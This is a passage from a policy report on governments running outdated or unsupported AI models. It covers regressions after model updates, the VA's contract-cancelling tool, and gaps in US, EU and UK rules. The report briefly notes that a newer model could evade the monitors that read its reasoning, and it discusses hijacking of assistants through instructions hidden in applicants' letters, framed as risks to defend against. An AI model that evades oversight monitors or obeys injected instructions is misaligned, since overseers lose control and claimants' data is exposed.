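Ordinary mistakes can be harder to spot than attacks. If only one regional benefits office used a model that tended to leave out dates of diagnosis, its approval rate might stand out from the others, but if every office used that model, there would be no office without it to compare against.

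A new model can cause a shared failure as easily as an old one, but agencies have particular reasons to end up on the same old model. They choose from a short catalogue, and Microsoft has given GPT-4.1 an unusually long life in Azure Government. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one good test can serve every agency. Agencies that don't share their tests take on the risk of a shared failure without that benefit.

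### What has happened in government

The clearest case of an outdated language model causing errors in government comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a tool in two days that read the department's contracts and marked the ones the VA could cancel as "munchable". The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts in AI and procurement.

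The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, around 2,500 words, while OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The experts attributed at least some of the errors to the older models, so the department's procurement contributed to them.

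The tool had many other flaws. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but gave it no information about how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. After failing to extract any information from a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, the model marked it as munchable. A newer model could have read the whole contract and would probably have got more of the values right, but it would still have had to guess which services a hospital can do without.

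The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA said its staff reviewed contracts several times before ending any, and Lavingia said they had fixed the incorrect values. Nobody has shown that the model's age caused any contract to be cancelled.

The British police search is the other well-documented case. Two cases are little evidence, and agencies that don't test their models are unlikely to report what goes wrong with them. The laboratory results show that hijacking would work on models like those agencies use, but not how often anyone has tried it on a government system.

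### New versions break things too

Replacing a model can also cause harm. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested 23 models from four companies on a task close to some office work, grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a question. Human judges had already graded the same passages. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, a single prompt and a scoring scheme that broke each question into smaller ones, and changed only the model within each. Where the table gives two agreement figures, each is for a different year's set of questions.

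| Change of model | Instructions | Agreement with human judges before | Agreement after | Judgments that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Single prompt | 56%, 60% | 36%, 39% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Scoring scheme | 39%, 50% | 45%, 51% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Single prompt | 23%, 24% | 36%, 41% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | Single prompt | 36%, 41% | 23%, 24% | 21.8% |
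| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Single prompt | 45%, 52% | 47%, 51% | 2.3% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of the judgments that the earlier model got right. That can't be correct for the first row, because losing 28% of a 56–60% score would leave more than 36–39%. The figures fit if they are shares of all judgments, which would mean GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini got right.

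The same change of model made results much worse with one set of instructions and slightly better with the other, so an agency can't rely on a vendor's benchmark scores to predict how a change will affect its own assistant. Small updates within a generation were usually safer, but not always, and the detailed scoring scheme tended to make them less stable. Going back to an older model to save money also made results worse, as the Llama figures show.

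The single prompt is based on one that other researchers had tuned on an early GPT model, and that tuning may have favoured the older versions. An agency would normally adjust its instructions before switching versions. This takes work, and *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites a company that had to rewrite its instructions after each of two forced changes, one with a year's notice and the other with three months'.

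An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making some of its answers worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. One arithmetic question involved the weekly earnings of a teacher who gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is the amount for one weekday plus Saturday. A similar error in a benefits calculation could give a claimant the wrong payment, even if the new model were more accurate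 on average.

Sheng and Lu also tested signals, such as the new model's confidence, for predicting which answers would break. No signal worked best for every task or update. They tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but this gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. This option isn't available once a hosted model is retired.

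### When keeping the old model is safer

Replacing an old model risks regressions, and the old model also has a track record and is usually less able to do harm. The best models UK AISI tested completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and half by the time of its trends report. UK AISI has since reported that the length of cyber tasks models can finish on their own is doubling every few months, faster than before. Newer models can also be harder to supervise. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but under adversarial testing it could evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

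The argument that old models are safer because they are less capable is strong for a model that runs on its own, but weak for one that strangers can hijack. An old assistant with permission to send emails needs little skill to email a file to the wrong person. Limiting its access would protect the agency more than its limited abilities do.

The safest model to keep is one that does a narrow job, reads nothing an outsider could have written, can't act on its own and produces results that staff check. An old model that sorts the agency's own internal forms by type might qualify. Replacing it could break a working process and would add abilities the job doesn't need. The agency would still have to check the model on recent forms from time to time, because the forms can change.

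The balance is different for an assistant that reads letters from the public and can send emails. If the agency can't test the assistant against current attacks, it should replace the assistant or at least remove its email access, which the agency can do the same day. Removing access is also the better emergency measure when no tested replacement is ready, as in the State Department's case.

The summarising assistant falls in between. Its outputs affect people's incomes, and it reads letters that applicants could have tampered with, but caseworkers can open the original file. The agency should keep the old model only until a new one, with instructions adapted to it, does at least as well on the agency's own test files. Besides the average, the agency should look at the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of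 a commercial question-answering system, points out that having the old model makes this easier, because its answers show what quality users already accept. An agency that waits until after the retirement date loses that comparison unless it saved the old answers.

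## Do the rules on unsupported software cover AI models?

Several rules on old software and government AI apply to an unsupported model, but none would reliably get it removed from an agency's server. Suppose the benefits agency installed an open-weight model in early 2025 to summarise claimants' files. The developer has since released newer versions and no longer fixes or tests this one. The agency hasn't tested it since launch either. The summaries still read well, so nobody has complained.

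### The American rule on unsupported components

Federal agencies build their security plans from a catalogue of controls kept by NIST. One control, SA-22, deals with unsupported components and applies to systems at the Low, Moderate and High levels. It requires an agency to replace a component "when support for the components is no longer available" from its developer, vendor or manufacturer, or else to arrange support in-house or from another company (CSF Tools, *SA-22*).

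An AI model probably counts as a component, since OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) defines one as "a component of an information system". It is harder to say whether a model has lost its support. The examples of support in NIST's guidance on unsupported components, such as patches and maintenance contracts, suit ordinary products and do not include testing. The developer of an open-weight model may never have offered any of the listed kinds of support, so an agency could argue that none has ended.

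Even if the control applies, the agency could nominally comply by naming its own technician as the in-house support. A better option is to pay an outside company for support, which NIST's guidance allows for open-source software. This could work for an open-weight model, because anyone with the files can train it further.

The guidance also suggests keeping unsupported components off public networks. That would stop a hijacked assistant from sending files to a stranger, but it wouldn't prevent the hijacking, because the hidden instructions arrive in claimants' letters, which caseworkers load themselves.

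Auditors often check SA-22 with software. Tenable's *Unsupported System Components* lists automated checks, such as whether a computer runs a version of macOS or the PostgreSQL database that the vendor still supports. These checks depend on vendors stating which versions they support, and developers of open-weight models often don't. A scan of the benefits agency's server could therefore find nothing wrong if the operating system and runtime were current.

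NIST is now adapting its controls to AI through "overlays", which are ready-made selections of controls with extra guidance for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. NIST hoped to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no overlay when NIST updated it in January 2026. NIST had only an outline for predictive AI, which it put up for discussion that month (NIST, 2026). The benefits assistant uses generative AI, so its overlay will probably come after the one for predictive AI.

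Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the overlays will focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. That should help with hijacking, but it might not cover an assistant that summarises files badly because Congress has changed the eligibility rules.

### A forced removal date, for routers

According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued a directive on 5 February 2026 about "edge devices". These are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment between an agency's network and the internet. Attackers look for unsupported ones because they no longer get patches and are easy to reach from outside.

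According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list their devices that CISA considers out of support. They have a year to replace those that were already past their end-of-support dates and 18 months to remove the other devices they identified, so the deadlines fall in February and August 2027.

The directive doesn't apply to the benefits agency's model, because a server inside the network isn't an edge device. But it does show that a forced removal needs a list of unsupported products. According to Briefly's *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk*, CISA listed each device's product name, version number and end-of-support date, so agencies don't have to decide for themselves which devices are too old. Nobody keeps an equivalent list for AI models.

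A deadline for replacing models would also have to allow extra time for the agency to compare the new model with the old one, because the new one can get wrong cases that the old one got right. This is less of a concern with a router, since a new one does much the same job as the one it replaces.

### The rules for high-impact AI

M-25-21 comes closest to covering the benefits agency's model. It applies to existing as well as new AI, but not to national security systems, which have separate testing requirements under NSPM-11. Its strictest rules are for high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these uses. An agency that hasn't done so must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality."

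The practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment with a schedule for repeating it, and continued monitoring of performance and security. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in "the context of use or associated data", which should include new eligibility rules. These duties fall on the agency, so they still apply after the developer ends support. But OMB sets no interval for the tests and requires them only "where feasible".

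The agency must also have a plan for reassessing the AI after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which the agency uses it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Letting the assistant send emails would probably qualify. The developer's decision to stop testing would not, because it updates neither the AI nor the conditions of use. Better attacks wouldn't clearly qualify either, although CAISI's hijacking tests showed that they can make an earlier evaluation very misleading.

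The agency could avoid most of this by deciding that the use isn't high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, but an official could reason that caseworkers decide and the assistant only summarises. The official would have to explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with no tested replacement for its old model might well ask for a waiver on those grounds. The officer has to recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB, which would at least keep the model from being forgotten.

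OMB is unlikely to find the model through its annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field agencies may have to fill in. The fields include the date the use began, the vendor's name and, for high-impact uses, whether anyone tested the AI before launch and whether the agency has a monitoring process. There is no field for the model's name, version or release date, or the date of the last test. An agency that tested its assistant once in 2025 could still answer "yes" to the testing question in 2035.

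The White House (2025) announced M-25-21 with M-25-22, the memo on buying AI. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* summarises the requirements of M-25-22, which include robust testing and monitoring. These help when an agency buys a product, but the benefits agency's technician may have downloaded the model for free. If a contractor installed it instead, under a contract from early 2025, the memo would apply only once the agency exercised an option after the start of October 2025. GSA's AI clause also works through contracts, and FedRAMP covers cloud services, so a free model on the agency's own server could fall outside all three.

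The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has criticised the rules as hard to follow, finding that agencies and vendors struggle to work out at which stage of a purchase to assess the risks (FAS, 2026). A free download has no such stages, so the assessment is even easier to miss.

### Europe's long transition

A European benefits agency with the same server would face a stricter law, but not for several years. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates in the amended text, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates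 and transitional provisions* adds the date for the EU's shared databases.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New high-risk systems for listed uses, such as benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | AI already in the EU's shared border and police databases |

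Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant start date only if the system later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. For public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The European agency could therefore run its model unchanged for about five and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. It could also install the same system in more offices after 2027, because the exemption covers every copy as long as the design stays the same.

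This gives the agency a reason to keep the old model. Installing a newer one in 2028 might count as a significant change and bring in all the high-risk duties up to 31 months early. The Act doesn't settle whether a change of model counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, concludes that replacing the underlying model may count as a "substantial modification", a similar concept, depending on whether the original assessment allowed for it. But a system that is exempt under Article 111 may never have had such an assessment, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the agency not to replace the model.

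The long transition has some justification, because replacing old systems can take years and a hard deadline in 2027 might have led some authorities to switch off services that people rely on. But the EU could have allowed the same time without rewarding authorities that change nothing, for example by requiring a test of every exempt system during the transition.

From August 2030 the agency would have most of the duties itself. An organisation that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system becomes that system's "provider" under the Act, so it must assess the system and monitor it in use. The company that supplies the model must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts most free and open-source suppliers from this, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer that has abandoned a model seems unlikely to sign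 such an agreement for it.

The agency might also avoid the high-risk category altogether. A provider can decide that a system only does preparatory work for somebody else's assessment and poses no significant risk. This is much like the American argument that the assistant only summarises. The provider has to document its reasoning, and regulators can overrule the decision.

Like M-25-21, the Act requires a full reassessment when the system changes in an unplanned way, not when it reaches a certain age. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a problem this can miss. A hospital uses one AI tool to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set ward alarms based on those scores. The maker of the first tool updates it as planned, and the scores shift. The alarms may then become less reliable, although nobody has changed the second tool and neither product has undergone a substantial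 modification.

### A minimum support period

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Its main duties, which start in December 2027, fall on manufacturers, so an agency that keeps using a product after its support ends isn't breaking this law. The Act probably doesn't cover an open-weight model published for free in 2025.

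The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will matter more for AI products that agencies buy from 2028 onwards, since each should come with an end date for its support. That support will cover security, not the quality of the answers, so a model could have five years of it and still give increasingly outdated answers. The law also overlaps with the EU's amended AI Act, which treats a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements as meeting its own cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This saves companies some duplicate paperwork.

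### Britain's guidance

Britain relies mostly on guidance. Its official definition of a legacy system includes systems that have lost supplier support, so the benefits agency's server would probably qualify if it belonged to a British department. The department would then be expected to assess the risk and plan a remedy, but it might not have the money to carry it out, since even some of the government's riskiest legacy systems have no funding for repairs. The government's 2025 AI Playbook sensibly advises officials to manage AI tools over their full life cycle, but it sets no date for replacing a model.

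A definition based on supplier support would also miss some of the worst cases. The police's face-matching algorithm came from a company that was still in business and selling newer versions, so it might never have counted as unsupported, even after a government laboratory found that it was biased.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American authorities jointly urge organisations to act on unsupported edge devices, in a fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. But the removal deadlines bind only American federal civilian agencies.

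### What is missing

The table compares the four sets of rules that come closest to binding an agency with an unsupported model.

| Rule | Defines end of support for a model? | Records the model's version? | What triggers a retest? | Removal date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's security controls | No, only for components in general | Only if the agency lists the model as a component | No specific trigger for models | No |
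| CISA's edge-device directive | No | No, only the versions of devices | Nothing | Yes, but only for edge devices |
| M-25-21 | No | No | A significant modification, or the agency's own schedule | No, but use must stop if the agency neglects the minimum practices |
| EU AI Act | No | The system's version, in its documentation | A change nobody planned for | No, only a date for compliance |

The missing definition causes most of the other problems. An agency can't set a removal date without knowing when support ended, and nobody announces that for an open-weight model. The missing version record is the next most important gap, because an auditor who doesn't know which model is on the server can't tell how old it is.

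### Are the existing controls enough?

One can argue that agencies need no new rules, only a broader reading of the ones they have, since a model is a file on a server. NIST's catalogue already has agencies keep an inventory of their components, monitor them and replace the unsupported ones, and M-25-21 adds testing for the uses that matter most. NIST seems to take a similar view, since its overlays are meant to work alongside an organisation's existing controls, and organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. FAS found that agencies already have trouble with the volume of AI guidance, and more of it could make things worse.

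This is mostly right about what the rules allow. A diligent agency could use them to find its old model, notice that the developer had stopped supporting it, and either replace it or pay someone to maintain it.

Agencies have often failed to apply these rules even to ordinary software, where the rules are much clearer. SA-22 was already in the previous edition of NIST's catalogue, yet some of the critical legacy systems that GAO studied in 2025 ran on unsupported hardware or software. CISA's directive on edge devices is in line with an existing OMB policy on managing information, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. If the older rules had worked, CISA would hardly have needed to order agencies to remove their old routers. The directive added a list, deadlines and a duty to report. An agency with a forgotten model has none of these to remind it, and is also the least likely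 to read the rules broadly enough to cover AI models.

OMB and NIST could close the gaps without a new law. OMB could add the model's name, version, release date and last test date to the inventory, which agencies already fill in every year. In its overlay for generative AI, NIST could define a model as having lost support once a year has passed without anyone testing it on current work and against current attacks. That definition would work for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on an announcement from the developer. It would also cover a hosted model that still gets every security patch but that nobody tests. An agency could restore support at any time by running the test or using a recent one from another agency with similar work.

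CISA or OMB could then set a removal date, perhaps six months after support lapses. Some agencies would run a superficial test to restart that period, so the inventory should also list who did the testing. The rule would also need an exception for copies of models that an agency keeps offline only to check old decisions.

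## How fast will frontier AI enter state functions, and is slowness a danger?

Half of American public employees will probably use AI at work every week by about 2029. AI systems that decide benefit claims on their own may not be common until well into the 2030s. An office chatbot needs little more than permission and a subscription, while a system that decides claims also needs clean data, a legal basis and some way to catch its mistakes. Some researchers fear that this slowness will leave the government unable to govern AI, and others think it prevents considerable harm.

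### Why AI purchases stall

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between 2018 and early 2025. They picked the purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is. But officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, described the same six difficulties.

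| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA officials struggled to write criteria for choosing the supplier of a claims-processing tool |
| Rights to data | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't share an AI tool's damage assessments with state partners |
| Slow buying | VA contracts can take two years to award |
| Vague requirements | The Pentagon couldn't hold early suppliers of Maven, its targeting system, to weekly deliverables |
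| Testing | NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet |
| Unpredictable costs | A supplier proposed about $300,000 per vehicle per year for the Army's targeting software |

The Army rejected that last offer, which would have cost more than $500 million a year.

VA leaders blamed their two-year wait on market research and on an approval process that can take up to a year. They told GAO that at that pace, agencies are "no longer purchasing innovation." Their complaint is reasonable, because Microsoft normally withdraws a hosted model after 18 months. An agency that picked a model at the start of a two-year purchase could lose it before signing the contract.

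Buying faster can make testing harder, though. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters, and it would have missed its deadlines if it had waited for a new contract. It used an existing contract instead, but under that contract's terms it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

Agencies also lose what they learn. In January 2023 the VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. The VA didn't record the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-mapping model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they didn't record that either. By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 tools. All four agencies have agreed to start collecting lessons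 from their AI purchases, an inexpensive step they should have taken sooner.

### A forecast by function

The last column of this table estimates when AI will be routine at large American agencies, meaning that it does or assists at least half of the relevant work. The ranges are judgements, and each has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the real date. An agency could meet this definition with a model that is a year or more old, so the dates for the newest models would be later.

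| Function | Present state | Main obstacle | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistance | About half a million Pentagon staff use a chatbot almost daily | Training and running costs | 2027–2029 |
| New software | Coding tools are available in government clouds | Security of AI that can run programs | 2027–2029 |
| Replacing the worst old systems | Many plans run to 2030 or later, or have no end date | Undocumented rules, staff and funding | 2031–2036 |
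| Case processing | Scattered tools at agencies such as the VA and Social Security | Data in old systems | 2029–2033 |
| Decisions about individuals | 445 high-impact uses, not all in operation | Law and public trust | 2031–2037 for simple approvals |
| Military and intelligence analysis | More than 100,000 people use Maven | Secure computing capacity | 2027–2029 |

The estimate for office assistance starts from Gallup's surveys, in which the share of public-sector employees who use AI at least a few times a week rose from 10% in mid-2023 to 21% in late 2025. If that share keeps following a logistic curve and everybody eventually adopts, it will pass 50% in autumn 2029. That date is probably a little late, because the dollar deals and GenAI.mil arrived only at the end of the survey period. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explaining GenAI.mil's growth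 in June, said the rules had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". According to the Department of War (2026), staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform within six months, though many may be small personal tools. On the other hand, GSA chose to charge by use for USAi partly because it doesn't expect most employees to use it much.

An assistant that only suggests code to a programmer is about as risky as a chatbot, but an agent that also runs the code is riskier because a stranger could hijack it. Some agencies are delaying or abandoning agent projects because they have no clear security framework to follow, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. NIST could remove much of this obstacle by publishing the tiered guidance Mahmood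 proposes.

AI should help with old code too, since the first step in replacing a 50-year-old program is to find out what it does. A model can read the COBOL, describe each rule in plain English and draft the new version. The benefits agency could then run a million past claims through both programs and look at every payment that differs. But the model can't reliably tell whether a difference is an old bug or the result of a forgotten court case, so somebody who knows benefits law has to decide. The agency would still have to rebuild the connections to other agencies' systems and run both programs for a while.

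Agencies replaced three of the ten critical systems on GAO's 2019 list in a little under six years. At that pace, replacing five of ten, starting today, would take about nine and a half years, until 2036. If AI doubled the pace, it would take until 2031.

For case processing, the main problem is getting access to the files. The Pentagon told its components in May 2021 to build catalogues of their data. In January 2026 Hegseth had to order them to hand over whatever they had within 30 days, according to the Department of War. In a Gartner survey of 138 people in government organisations worldwide, 41% named siloed strategies as a key challenge and 31% named legacy systems, IT-Online reports. American law can also slow improvements after launch. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and getting that approval takes six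 to nine months, according to Brookings. If the benefits agency began a new purchase in 2027, spent two years on the contract and another year connecting and testing the assistant, the assistant would reach routine use in 2030. An agency that used an existing contract could be faster.

Published forecasts for decisions are much bolder. Gartner (2026) expects at least 80% of governments to use AI agents for routine decisions by 2028. That may well come true, but a government could count towards the 80% by using one agent in one office. Gartner (2025) made the stronger prediction that 60% of government agencies would use agents to automate more than half of their transactions with citizens by 2029, up from less than 10% in 2025. This seems too fast for agencies that take two years to sign a contract, unless most of those transactions are as simple as a change of address. Gartner sells advice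 to the officials who would make these purchases, so it has a commercial interest in their seeing them as urgent. It also expects 70% of agencies to require explainable AI and human involvement by 2029, according to *Governments to deploy AI agents, tighten oversight by 2029* (Lagonsin, 2026). If an official has to check each decision properly, much of the time saved is lost.

Agencies will probably automate approvals long before refusals. A wrong approval costs the government money, while a wrong refusal can leave somebody without an income, and that person will want reasons and an appeal. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to survey figures that Brookings cites, so a minister who automated refusals would take a large political risk to save some staff time. I don't expect many agencies to refuse claims without human review before 2037, if they ever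 do. European authorities may take longer, since the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to new systems for benefits and policing from December 2027.

The military has the most money and the fewest legal obstacles. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal AI spending is rising sharply and is concentrated in the Pentagon, though the government as a whole is still experimenting. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud but only about five weeks for GPT-5.2, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth's strategy also calls for offices to accept each other's security authorisations quickly, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A shortage of secure computing capacity may now hold analysts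 back more than approvals do. The forecast leaves out weapons that choose their own targets because their timing depends mostly on the rules, which Trump ordered revised in June.

### What could speed things up

Falling prices help most with office work. Answers of a given quality tend to get cheaper as vendors release smaller models, but the newest versions often cost much more than the ones they replace. GSA therefore repeatedly tests the leading models on USAi to see whether a new version is worth the extra money. Specialised products can cost far more, as the Army found. An agency that can't predict its bill has a good reason to keep its AI project small.

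Staff losses give an agency more reason to automate, but they also leave it with fewer people to choose the tool, test it and notice its mistakes. Brookings counted 160 federal job listings for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. In 2024 alone, 318 listings mentioned AI skills. Many of the AI specialists hired before the cuts were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. A separate Brookings article argues that DOGE's rush to modernise in early 2025 may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. The losses will probably speed up the purchase of ready-made chatbots and slow down work that requires people who understand the old systems.

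The government can't easily solve this by hiring. Mahmood notes that most federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and even senior posts at $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Still, the US Tech Force, which offers technical jobs in government for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. Short stints in government evidently appeal to people who wouldn't take a permanent job there.

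### Does a slow state lose control of AI?

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes the most thorough case that the US government's slowness is dangerous. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its argument has four steps:

1. Government is behind the private sector. For example, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI.
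2. The gap will probably widen. The old causes of delay remain, while companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next version.
3. Advanced AI will create problems that are fast and technically difficult, such as AI companies taking important actions that regulators don't understand.
4. A government without AI of its own won't be able to respond, so companies will end up regulating themselves.

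Vaintrob adds two dangers. Power could shift towards AI companies, or towards whichever part of the government adopts AI first. Agencies that wait may also have to automate in a hurry after a crisis, with less time to test and fewer vendors to choose from.

The second step rests partly on a point about growth. Vaintrob argues that if AI progress is faster than linear, then a fixed delay produces a growing gap. If C(*t*) is the ability of the best model at time *t* and the government is *L* months behind, then

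gap = C(*t*) − C(*t* − *L*)

Suppose *L* is 14 months, roughly the average age of the chat models in Azure Government in June 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year, so the government's model stays about 16 points behind the best one. But an adviser at the Department of Transportation says that model capabilities double roughly every seven months (Bennet 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). At that rate, the government's model is always a quarter as capable as the best one, and the absolute difference doubles every seven months.

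Whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured, and the measure should suit the task. If a task gets no harder over time, like summarising a disability claim, the agency will eventually have a model that is good enough and the gap will stop mattering. The gap matters most when the government faces an opponent with newer tools, such as a hacker or a company whose products it has to inspect.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. AI regulators have mostly lacked laws to enforce and politicians willing to pass them, and a better chatbot provides neither. A few small offices can also do a lot of the technical work. CAISI and its British counterpart test leading models without the rest of the government using AI heavily. Vaintrob partly accepts this, since the paper recommends concentrating on key agencies such as NIST and CISA rather than on adoption everywhere.

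Heavier use could also make a government less willing to regulate its suppliers. Vaintrob acknowledges this risk but replies that a government with no expertise of its own would be even easier to influence. The quarrel with Anthropic gives some evidence on both sides. The government was willing to punish a company whose model it used, but the Pentagon needed months to remove the model. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, write that the United States is buying a technology it "cannot easily walk away from."

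Vaintrob's best argument seems to me to be the danger of rushed adoption later, because governments have already rushed. The VA's contract-cutting tool took two days to write and ran on a model too limited to read a whole contract. Vaintrob suggests preparing outside the government, with standby teams of experts and tools that agencies could install quickly. But an outside tool would still need security approval, a contract and trained staff, so preparation would help far more if agencies approved and tested the tools in advance.

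### Two ways to buy faster

Mahmood shares Vaintrob's worry about falling behind but focuses on spending rules. The Pentagon must label its funds as research, procurement or maintenance. Modern software needs all three at once, because its supplier keeps developing it while people use it. Purchases can stall for months while officials look for money with the right label. Since 2019 a pilot scheme has let some Pentagon programmes pay for all three from a single research budget, and Mahmood wants Congress to do the same for AI.

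Mahmood also wants more agencies to be able to use "other transaction" agreements, which are largely exempt from the normal purchasing regulations. The Pentagon signed four of these with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. They attract companies that won't accept federal accounting rules, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. That risk is reasonable for a prototype but not for a system that affects people's benefits, where OMB says agencies may need more transparency than usual.

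The single budget is the better of the two ideas because it removes a delay while keeping existing checks. It could also improve maintenance, since officials could move money from development to testing when a model changes.

### The case against haste

A hurried agency is likely to leave out contract terms it will need later. FEMA signed a contract that didn't give it the right to share its data, and it was too late to fix this when staff wanted to help other agencies with disaster recovery. The Pentagon wanted Maven's technology quickly, so it funded the project without clear requirements and had to add performance measures in later contracts. A GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves.

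Haste is most harmful when a system makes the same mistake in thousands of cases. Brookings mentions Australia as a warning, referring to the scheme known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the income they had reported with their annual income from tax records. Where it lacked details of when they had earned the money, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The government then demanded money back, and people had to find old payslips to prove that they didn't owe it.

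The government agreed in 2020 to refund about 470,000 Robodebt debts, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt didn't use a language model, and a more capable system would not have saved it, because the rule was wrong and the government's main motive was to save money. It would have helped if people who knew the claimants' real earnings had checked a few hundred cases, and if the government had been willing to stop when the check failed. An agency in a hurry to automate is likely to skip both steps.

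Supporters of slow adoption tend to play down its drawbacks. People wait months for decisions on benefits, and an accurate assistant that saved caseworkers an hour per file would get claimants paid sooner. The benefits agency should count those delays as harm too.

### AI as a normal technology

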